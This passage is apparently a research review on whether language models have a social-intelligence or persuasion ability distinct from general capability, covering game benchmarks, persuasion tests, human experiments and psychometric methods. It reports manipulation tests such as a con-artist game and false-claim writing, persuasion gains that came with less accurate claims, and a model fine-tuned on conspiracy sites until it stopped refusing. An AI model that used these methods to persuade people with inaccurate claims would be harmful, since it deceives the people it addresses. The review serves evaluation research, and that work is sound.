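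These games depend heavily on conversation. In Werewolves, where villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. Replacing the discussion with private reasoning didn't help. So even a task this social can rank models much as a science exam does.

The two economic games, bargaining and card trading, gave a very different ranking, which correlated at −0.05 with MMLU-Pro. He and colleagues checked whether noise could explain such differences by comparing rankings from random halves of the data. The reliability of the economic ranking was 0.68. If it differed from the overall ranking only because of noise, the two would correlate at about 0.82, the square root of 0.68, but they correlated at 0.04. However, the economic ratings reliably separated only GPT-5-mini from the rest, so the order of the other nine models means little.

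Some of these differences don't look like differences in social skill. In the bargaining game, the player with more tokens wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Accepting such offers makes sense if the goal is to collect tokens, but not if it is to beat the opponent.

Playing badly can even raise a model's rank in a game. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest overall rating but came first in Insider, in which a group guesses a word with secret help from one informed player and then tries to identify that player. Its group asked such poor questions that the informed player usually had to name the word, which revealed who that player was.

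### Whether one social scale is enough

*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) tests whether a single scale of social intelligence can describe language models. Eight models, with 24 billion to about a trillion parameters, played 928 games of five kinds, including sharing a limited resource and forming alliances to eliminate rivals. In each round the models exchanged messages, predicted one another's actions and then acted. The rules of each game determined the scores.

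One rating per model predicted which of two models would do better with an AUC of 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. A more complex version gave each model up to seven skills and each game a weight on every skill, much as in multidimensional IRT. The AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.70, so the extra skills barely improved the predictions.

The result supports a modest common factor across these games, but the analysis included no technical tests, so that factor could be general capability. The ranking fits this explanation, since GPT-5 came first and the larger model rated higher in both families with two sizes of model. Re-estimating the ratings from 200 random subsamples of the games showed some noise. Eight models are also too few to distinguish seven skills, so the flat AUC is only weak evidence against there being several social abilities.

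Shoresh and colleagues predicted results better from what the models did in each game. A language model rated how much each player's messages influenced the others. Combining this rating with six other measures raised the AUC to 0.75, even for models left out of the fitting. Influence and being predictable to others had the largest weights, while planning and accurately predicting others had the smallest. Theory of mind tests mainly measure whether a model can predict other people, so they may miss much of what makes a model successful among them. But the researchers measured influence in the same games whose results it predicted, so it may partly reflect how a particular game went.

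### Understanding a feeling and responding to it

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares social understanding and interaction in nine models. Its test, FACET, measures accuracy on 300 questions about recognising emotions, predicting them and judging social situations. Models also reply to people describing their troubles. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

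GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both Chinese and English, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2's accuracy was below average, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between average accuracy and average reply rating is −0.30 in Chinese and −0.32 in English. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.45. A close positive relationship is therefore unlikely on this test, but there may be no relationship.

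The judge was also one of the nine models. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidates' ratings with those of professional counsellors. It did not obviously favour its own replies, which ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English. They report significance tests for GPT-5's results against particular other models, but no error margins for the main scores.

Style seems to explain much of GPT-5's low ranking. It tended to give structured advice and lists of options, and the scoring put long replies at a disadvantage. Its English rating was only 604 for natural expression, but 1,474 for helping people cope, the second highest of the nine. An instruction to use fewer lists may be enough to correct this, so the low ranking is poor evidence that GPT-5 lacks a social ability.

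*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) separated the same two steps using 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Eight models explained the other person's motives and feelings and wrote replies, and three people scored the results. Here, models that understood the other person better tended to write better replies. Each model's average on the three scores for understanding the other person had a rank correlation of 0.67 with its score for replies written without the explanation. The main exception was Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, which came last for understanding the other person but fifth for its replies.

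The opposite signs in the two studies could be due to chance, but the studies also define a good reply differently. FACET rewards warmth and natural expression. SI-Bench gives full marks only to replies that steer the conversation and convey "social value and personal charisma". A gentle reply to an upset friend could do well on FACET and get half marks on SI-Bench.

EQ-Bench is another test of emotional intelligence. According to Lv and colleagues, the original version tested how well models understood emotions and judged their intensity, while EQ-Bench 3 uses role-play, such as mediating a dispute at work.

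Explicit reasoning, which usually helps on technical tests, made replies worse in SI-Bench. Replies that models wrote after a step-by-step analysis beat their direct replies only 31% to 49% of the time. The human expert's replies after analysis also beat the expert's direct replies only 43% of the time, so the required format of the analysis may be partly responsible. Huang and colleagues suggest that the analysis led models to apply a strategy too literally.

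### How many skills count as social

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides social intelligence into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower skills. These include noticing social cues, communicating, keeping a consistent personality, learning from feedback, knowing cultural rules and making moral judgements. SI-Bench lists 12 difficult situations, such as sarcasm, rejection and tests of commitment. Experts agreed on the NICE categories, but this doesn't show that language models differ along 11 separate dimensions, or that all 11 belong to one social ability.

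For each of the 137 NICE questions, a model must put three possible responses in order, and it gets credit only if the whole order is correct. Of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores but the lowest scores for communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall score and the highest for communication. Qi and colleagues conclude that communication appears to be a relatively independent skill.

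The evidence for this is thin, because communication has only 12 questions. Scores range from 36% to 50%, a difference of less than two questions, and each has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers ran every model three times and got mostly the same answers, so randomness in the models' output doesn't explain the ranking. But a different set of 12 communication questions might rank the models differently. The researchers resampled the questions to estimate error ranges, which are about 7 points either way for the overall scores.

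The six studies differ in how they score social skill and how they treat measurement error:

| Study | Models | Scoring | Treatment of measurement error | Technical tests compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | Answer key | No estimate | Nine academic benchmarks |
| He and colleagues | 10 | Rules of the games | Random halves and resampling | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and others |
| Shoresh and colleagues | 8 | Rules of the games | Resampling | None |
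| Lv and colleagues | 9 | Answer key, and a language model as judge | Significance tests for some pairs | None |
| Qi and colleagues | 5 | Answer key | Repeated runs and resampling | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 | Three human raters | Agreement between raters (0.71) | None |

### Social and technical scores in one analysis

None of these six studies fits one IRT or factor model to social and technical items together. Some broader factor analyses come closer, but include only isolated social tests. However, He and colleagues published social and technical scores for the same ten models, which allows a rough check of whether the two kinds of test rank models differently.

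The most promising scores measure how well models keep secrets. In Chameleon, players give clues to show that they know a secret word without revealing it to an impostor. In Spyfall, they must avoid naming a shared location that the spy doesn't know. Success at keeping these secrets correlated at only 0.34 to 0.51 with scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but at 0.85 (Chameleon) and 0.91 (Spyfall) with scores on FANToM.

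If only general capability linked secret keeping with FANToM, the correlation should largely disappear after removing the part of each that general capability predicts. MMLU-Pro can stand in for general capability, and the published scores give it a rank correlation of 0.58 with FANToM. Taking 0.51, the top of the reported range, as its correlation with secret keeping, the remaining correlation for Chameleon is

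(0.85 − 0.51 × 0.58) / √((1 − 0.51²)(1 − 0.58²)) = 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.88 for Spyfall. Both are the kind of residual correlation expected from a social dimension.

Two of the models illustrate the pattern. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-27B have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, and Qwen3-4B is better on GPQA. Gemma3-27B is better on most of the social measures:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-27B |
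|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| GPQA | 51.7 | 42.8 |
| ToMBench | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| FANToM | 27.3 | 41.8 |
| PrivacyLens (recognising private information) | 89.0 | 98.9 |
| Rating in hidden-opponent games | 917 | 1054 |

Based on the gap in the last row, Gemma3-27B should win about 69% of the time against Qwen3-4B in those games. Qwen3-4B ranks above Gemma3-27B on ConfAIde, another privacy test. But ConfAIde counts a leak whenever a model names the person whose secret is at stake, even outside the reply it proposes, and Gemma3-27B often named that person while explaining how its reply protected them.

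This is the best sign of a social dimension in the six studies, but it is based on ten models from three developers. All four Qwen models named the location in at least 19% of their Spyfall games, while the two larger Gemma models did so less often. If models from one developer share strengths and weaknesses, the data contain fewer than ten independent cases. The models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

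The Chameleon measure covers only the clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never stated the secret word as a clue, but GPT-5-mini's players named it in the later discussion in 70% of games, and GPT-4o's players did so in 96%. Both models would look much worse at keeping secrets if the measure included the discussion.

MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of general capability. Gemma3-27B has nearly seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and may be better at many things that exam questions don't test, such as keeping track of who said what in a long conversation, which FANToM and Spyfall both require. The residual correlation could therefore come from a broader ability to follow conversations, which would also help a model summarise a meeting or find an error in a transcript.

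## Whether persuasion scores follow general capability

Dealing with people involves more than following a conversation, and persuasion tests measure whether a model can change what someone thinks or does. If persuasion is a separate ability, different persuasion tests should rank models in a similar order, even among models of equal general capability.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked both with nine published tests that need no human participants. They ran each test on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini was the target of persuasion in the seven tests that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in every test that needed one. Each model's capability score was the average of its standardized results on MMLU-Pro and on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

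| Test | What the model has to do | Reliability | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a view on a social or political issue | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourage someone to eat less meat | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | 0.97 | 0.58 |
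| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a factual error | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group debate | 0.74 | Not analysed |

Reliability, the agreement between random halves of a test, was at least 0.82 for eight of the nine tests. Mislead Debate was less reliable, largely because a limit on message length cut some answers short, and the researchers left it out of most of the analysis.

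The eight tests are reliable enough that any two could correlate at 0.86 or more if they measured the same thing. Their rank correlations averaged 0.25, and none exceeded 0.73. Correcting for noise raised the average to 0.29. Seven different models came first on at least one of the full set of nine tests.

Scores on five tests correlated with general capability, at between 0.58 and 0.90. Subjective Opinion ranked the models more like the capability score did than like any other persuasion test did, so an evaluator who already had MMLU-Pro scores would learn little from it. The correlation for Benign Request was 0.50, just within the range that random orderings of fifteen models often produce.

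The tests also agree with each other partly because their scores depend on capability. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01 once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted. Across all eight tests, the same adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Models that decline to persuade

Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of open persuasion, in which the model argues for a view or a harmless request. It was among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim). It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay, and a refusal scored zero.

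When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Leaving out Fable's refusals in MakeMeSay accounted for more than half of that rise.

Models can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, the model must write a paragraph supporting a factual error, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the error in 64% of its paragraphs. If corrections are counted along with refusals, models declined between 12% and 84% of the time. Models that declined more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

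The score on such a test is roughly the share of tasks the model attempts multiplied by its success rate when it tries. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted about 36% of the paragraphs and succeeded on 91% of those, which gives a score of about 33%. A model that attempted 88% and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score about 55%, well above GPT-5.6 Sol, despite succeeding much less often when it tries.

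More capable models declined more often, which explains why False Claim correlated negatively with capability. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that supported the error, the ranking followed capability, and the test's average correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

That is strong evidence that the original ranking mostly reflected willingness, but weaker evidence about ability, because models chose which errors to support. If GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the most obvious errors and argued for the more plausible ones, its 91% success rate would overstate its ability. Comparing models only on errors that all of them had supported would be fairer.

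Willingness may not be a single trait either. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier study of six models in six manipulation settings, where how a model ranked for manipulation in one setting barely predicted its rank in the others (average rank correlation 0.055). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that experiments on human participants have generally not tracked how often a model manipulates people without being asked.

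### Why agreement was weakest among the strongest models

The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The little agreement between tests came mainly from the smallest models, which scored near the bottom on most of them.

The five frontier models' narrower range of capability probably explains part of the difference. They span only 0.8 points on the study's capability scale, compared with 2.6 for the ten local models, and a narrower range lowers the correlations, as it does with other benchmarks. Refusals also had more effect in the frontier group, which included Fable. The simulated listener, GPT-4.1-mini, may be weak enough that every strong model persuades it easily, which would hide differences between them.

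Five models are too few to show that persuasion tests never agree about frontier models. But an evaluator deciding whether to release a new model would compare it with models like these five, and its score on one persuasion test would be a poor guide to its score on another.

### Scale and persuasion in experiments with people

Simulated listeners may not respond as people do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments with people. In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

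The researchers gave one set of open models the same post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. These models differed mainly in scale, measured by the computing power used to train them. Each tenfold increase in scale raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 percentage points (95% interval: 1.42 to 2.25).

Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase in scale added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be equal in scale. On the trend across all models, a hundredfold increase in scale would add only 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

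These results show that persuasion does not depend on scale alone, but scale is not the same as general capability. OpenAI's extra post-training may have made GPT-4o better at many things, including persuasion. If so, the newer version would have a higher capability score too, and the persuasion gap between the two versions would not be evidence of a separate skill.

An earlier experiment with single political messages, which Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite, somewhat supports the link with capability. Larger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for basic task completion, such as writing coherently and staying on topic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another experiment with human participants, on nine controversial topics, which found a strong positive correlation between general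 capability and success at persuasion.

### Training a model to persuade

A better way to test whether persuasiveness can increase on its own is to train for it and change nothing else. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this with a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest.

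Using a reward model to choose among replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama models, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 7.3 points without it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain can't have come from Llama becoming more capable in general, because choosing among its replies doesn't change the model itself. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model's gain depended on a much larger model. The average gain for the developers' own models was only 0.6 points.

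The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no reliable difference. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a study in which 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing.

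The 0.30 gain is hard to interpret. Before this training, the model refused to make texts more persuasive, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They measured the gain against that version of the model, so some of it may come from relearning how to write an ordinary argument. The design shows that willingness and ability can need separate training.

Two studies with simulated listeners suggest that persuasion can be trained separately from general capability, but neither is conclusive. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to choose better persuasion strategies in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, the source of the False Claim test. The models' MMLU scores moved by less than 0.4 points, so their general capability hardly changed. But their persuasion success without instructions about strategy did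 not change much either, rising by 1.3 and 1.6 points for two models and falling by 3.6 for the third.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, report a larger effect. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for shifting another model's opinion, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. They also found that stronger models were more persuasive before this training. The two findings are compatible, since a skill can rise with general capability and still improve with direct training.

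### What the extra persuasion consists of

Even if persuasion is a skill separate from general capability, it might have little to do with understanding people. In the 2025 experiments, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of its persuasive effect. Differences in that number explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among developers' own models. Telling a model about the participant added less than half a point to its effect. Prompts that asked it to appeal to the participant's values or draw out their experiences did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

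The extra claims were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one, and the reward model lowered it by 2 points for the Llama models.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, but also wrote longer replies, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers restricted the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving the models level with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' ratings of argument strength fell by 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by 7.

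The same models got very different persuasion scores depending on how much they were allowed to write. A test with a tight word limit could therefore rank models differently from one without, even if their skill with people had not changed.

A model's score for changing opinions also might not predict how well it raises money. The researchers note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at prompting political action. In their own test of behaviour, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain to people what a donation to a children's charity would achieve, and it raised more money than professional fundraisers did.

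### Differences that refusals can't explain

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least, with GPT and Gemini models in between. The order was broadly the same on immigration and the minimum wage. Refusals do not explain the differences between models, because only one conversation in either experiment involved a refusal.

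In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants who took its side by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. The prompt could change this order. When the models were told simply to persuade, GPT-5 came first with 20 points, and Claude had 17. When they were told to rely on facts and evidence, GPT-5 dropped to 11 points and came last, while Claude rose to 20. These estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-5's drop is large.

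Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the fact-based prompt, which complicates the earlier finding that more information makes a model more persuasive. Citing sources and numbers did not predict larger changes of opinion, but urging people to take a concrete action did. The difference from the earlier experiments may be partly due to the models, since the fact-based prompt helped Claude and Grok.

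Four models per experiment are too few to tell whether the ranking follows general capability. The ranking does show that frontier models can differ in how persuasive they are when all of them attempt it.

### What a factor analysis should find

Persuasion may be general capability plus willingness to persuade, or it may be a separate skill that post-training can improve without raising general capability. The two accounts predict different results from a factor analysis that includes several persuasion tests alongside technical ones.

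If persuasion depends only on general capability and willingness, then when models actually try to persuade, their scores should load on the general factor and the residuals should be uncorrelated across tests. If models also differ in a separate persuasion skill, scores on persuasion tests with quite different formats should correlate more strongly than the tests' loadings on the general factor predict.

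Including refusals would distort the correlation between the two tests. If the same models decline both tests, the scores will correlate more strongly, and the analysis may produce a "persuasion" factor that reflects a trained disposition, like the strictness found in safety benchmarks. If different models decline each test, the correlation will fall and could hide a real skill.

The five tests of open persuasion allow a rough check for a separate persuasion skill, because models rarely refuse them. Scores on these tests correlate with one another at 0.56 on average. If general capability were all the tests had in common, the expected correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with the capability score, which averages 0.42. A separate skill would have to explain the remaining 0.14. That difference is small, and with fifteen models it could easily be chance. The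 capability score also comes from only two benchmarks, so a broader score might explain more of the correlation between the tests.

Capability and willingness to persuade therefore fit these data fairly well. But the data can't rule out a separate persuasion skill that training can improve, because the fifteen models may hardly differ in how much their developers trained them to persuade. Adding the Llama models with and without the reward model would introduce such a difference. If a persuasion factor then appeared, researchers would still have to check whether it measured skill with people or the number of claims a model makes.

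## What a study would need in order to find a social dimension

Psychologists met a similar problem in the 1930s with the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared its parts with those of a general test, the George Washington Mental Alertness Test. Three social parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.28 on average. They correlated at 0.33 with mental alertness parts that used a different kind of task. Since the social parts were less closely related to each other than to these mental alertness parts, the results did not support a separate social ability.

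Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called Thorndike's study the classic case of a failure of discriminant validity. A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with tests of other abilities, and convergent validity if it agrees with different ways of measuring the same ability. To find a social dimension in language models, a study has to establish both.

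### Scoring each ability in more than one way

Every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the ability. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured pupils' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school in two ways, through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, apparently because a pupil who seemed nice got high ratings for everything. The rating and the word-association test for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

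A language model that judges other models' replies could do the same, for example by rewarding a fluent style on every test it scores. This would be easy to miss if a judge scored all the social tests and an answer key scored all the technical ones.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several abilities by each of several methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same ability by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than scores for different abilities, even those measured by the same method. The abilities should also correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

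Two invented cases show why the full table is necessary. In both, technical tests load 0.7 on general capability. In the first case, social tests load 0.92 on a separate social ability, which correlates at 0.76 with general capability, and the judge is unbiased. In the second case, there is no separate social ability, so social tests load 0.7 on general capability, and every score from the judge also loads 0.6 on the judge's taste.

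| Pair of tests | Separate social ability | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two social tests, both scored by the judge | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Social test scored by the judge, technical test scored by an answer key | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Social test scored by the judge, social test scored by its outcome | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Social and technical tests, both scored by the judge | 0.49 | 0.85 |

An evaluator with only the first two rows can't tell the cases apart and would probably report a social ability in both. The last two rows distinguish them. To get those rows, the evaluator could score a customer-service test both by a judge's rating and by whether the customer accepts a solution. For a coding test, the evaluator could both run the code and have the judge review it.

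Two AI judges may share the same biases, so they are not fully independent methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) therefore uses human ratings as its main standard. AI judges rated all 2,500 responses, and people rated a sample of 300 chosen to cover all 25 models. No AI judge rated models from its own provider. A study looking for a social dimension could do the same at moderate cost.

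A second judge is still a useful check. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the judge in three of their persuasion tests, two rankings hardly changed, correlating at 0.97 or higher with the originals. The third, for Benign Request, correlated at only 0.73.

Campbell and Fiske point out that one tester may want to remove a response habit as an effect of the method, while another may want to measure it as a trait. For example, a warm style might be a bias in a test of understanding but part of the skill in a test of comforting people. Researchers should decide how to treat such a habit before they see the results.

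Statisticians have since built models that estimate ability and method factors together. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, warn that the most complete of these often fails to produce a usable solution, even on data simulated to suit it. They propose using several indicators to estimate a latent variable for each combination of ability and method, then testing Campbell and Fiske's requirements on the correlations among those variables. Their example has 18,047 students. A researcher with a few dozen language models would have to keep the number of combinations small.

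### What 56 benchmarks show about method

Among studies of language models, the one by Desai and colleagues comes closest to this design. They grouped 56 benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, then dropped four on which the best model barely beat the median model and four whose results depended heavily on answer format. For the other 48, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more alike than benchmarks in different groups.

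Capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked models similarly, but often no more so than benchmarks in different groups. Scoring method had a large effect. SGBench, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when both or neither used an AI judge (a coefficient of 0.53), while sharing a subject did not predict similar rankings (−0.06).

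They also compared benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they fitted one Rasch model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used each model to predict a held-out fifth of the answers. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
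| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| Two on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning and knowledge are no easier to separate than two reasoning benchmarks, but refusal and over-refusal are much easier. If social skill were a distinct ability, adding a second dimension should produce small gains for pairs of social tests and larger gains for pairs of one social and one technical test. These gains would probably be smaller than for refusal, since refusal and over-refusal scores move in opposite directions, a pattern that a single shared ability cannot represent.

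This collection can't show on its own whether models have a separate social ability, because Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one turn and tasks that need human scoring. That excludes negotiation and most other social interaction. But they released all the models' answers, so a researcher could run new social tests on some of the same models and compare the results with those from dozens of existing benchmarks.

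The analysis also does not remove the dominant general ability from the correlations. Desai and colleagues suggest removing it first, and a study looking for a social dimension would have to do so.

### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

Random error lowers correlations. A noisy social test will therefore correlate weakly with technical tests and may look separate when it isn't. Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

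corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a social test with a reliability of 0.80 correlates at 0.72 with a technical test whose reliability is 0.90. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.85, which cuts the gap from a perfect correlation by nearly half, from 0.28 to 0.15.

Because reliability is itself an estimate, Dementaviciute and colleagues used the lowest plausible value for each persuasion test, which makes the correction as large as possible. Most pairs of tests still had corrected correlations far below 0.7, a common standard for two tests of the same thing. Using the lowest plausible values would also be cautious when checking whether a social test is distinct from capability, because it raises the correlation between them. When checking whether two social tests agree,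 the cautious choice would be the highest plausible values.

The correction removes only the error that the reliability estimate captures. If reliability comes from comparing random halves of a test, anything that affects both halves counts as real, including a judge's taste. In the Reduce Meat test, random halves agreed at 0.82, but the rankings for the test's two simulated people correlated at −0.30. The pooled score was repeatable, but it did not measure a general skill at persuading people to eat less meat.

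### How many models the study needs

Take two social tests that both load λ on a social ability, which correlates at r with general capability. Assume for now that researchers know each model's general capability exactly. Their question is whether the two tests still correlate once they remove the part that capability predicts. The remaining, or partial, correlation is

ρ = λ²(1 − r²) / (1 − λ²r²)

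With λ = 0.9 and r = 0.9, as in the hardest case of the earlier two-ability example, this is 0.154 / 0.344, or 0.45. The number of models that gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level is about

n = (2.80 / artanh ρ)² + 4

The 2.80 is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus 0.84, for 80% power. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is nearly constant. For ρ = 0.45, the formula gives 38 models.

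| Correlation with capability (r) | Loading of each social test (λ) | Partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 276 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 203 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 840 |

Better tests help far more than extra models do. A test with a loading of 0.6 on social ability gets 36% of its variance from that ability, and one with a loading of 0.9 gets 81%. If the rest is random error from individual questions, making the weaker test 7.6 times as long would raise its loading to 0.9. A 12-question test of communication would need about 91 questions, which is much easier than finding 800 more models. Adding similar questions doesn't reduce error from the format or the scorer, so some of the new questions should come from different kinds of task.

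If capability is not known exactly, a study can appear to find a social ability that does not exist. Suppose there is no separate social ability, and both social tests load 0.9 on general capability. If the researcher controls for one technical test that also loads 0.9, the social tests will still have a partial correlation of 0.45, the same as in the case with a real social ability, because the control removes only part of what they share. The false partial correlation falls to 0.31 if the researcher controls for the average of two technical tests, and to 0.05 with the average of 18.

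Controlling for MMLU-Pro alone, or for a score based on two benchmarks, could make a social dimension appear where none exists. A study needs a broad set of technical tests and, preferably, a factor model that estimates capability and its measurement error together instead of treating an average score as true capability.

### Why a thousand models may count as fifty

The calculation assumes that the models are independent, but models built on the same base have learned from the same data, and later versions often go through similar training. If one of them is unusually good with people, the others probably are too, so testing them all adds little evidence about whether two social skills are correlated.

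Many models on public leaderboards are related to one another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models, of which about 98% were community variants built mostly on a small set of related base models. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's MMLU audit include 869 distinct models, which fall into 50 combinations of family and size.

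The loss can be estimated roughly. If n models come in families of m, and family accounts for a share c of the variance in each social residual, they carry about as much information about the correlation between residuals as this many independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)c²)

With 100 models in families of ten and c = 0.5, that is about 31. With 1,000 models in groups of 20 near-copies and c = 0.9, it is about 61.

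Testing the same models on more data sets doesn't increase the number of independent models. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) correlates six measures of reasoning over 28 observations, but these come from seven models, each tested on four data sets. One of the correlations fell from 0.87 to 0.15 when the researchers controlled for a third measure. They call their results indicative rather than conclusive because the observations overlap.

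A researcher can keep one model per family, or keep them all and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families. Desai and colleagues used the second method with 53 models from 31 families. A study of 31 independent models would have about a 70% chance of detecting the partial correlation of 0.45, so a study with excellent tests is just about feasible. There are far too few families for a study that needs 840 independent models.

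### Fitting item response models to so few models

With this few models, estimating the parameters of every question is risky. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They generated the answers from known values, so they could check how well each method recovered those values.

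One study compared four ways of fitting IRT models. Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the question parameters while averaging over each language model's possible abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, and variational inference approximates the same result faster. The fourth method trains a neural network. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities tend to cluster on leaderboards full of related models, so the scalable methods can be unreliable there even with thousands of entries.

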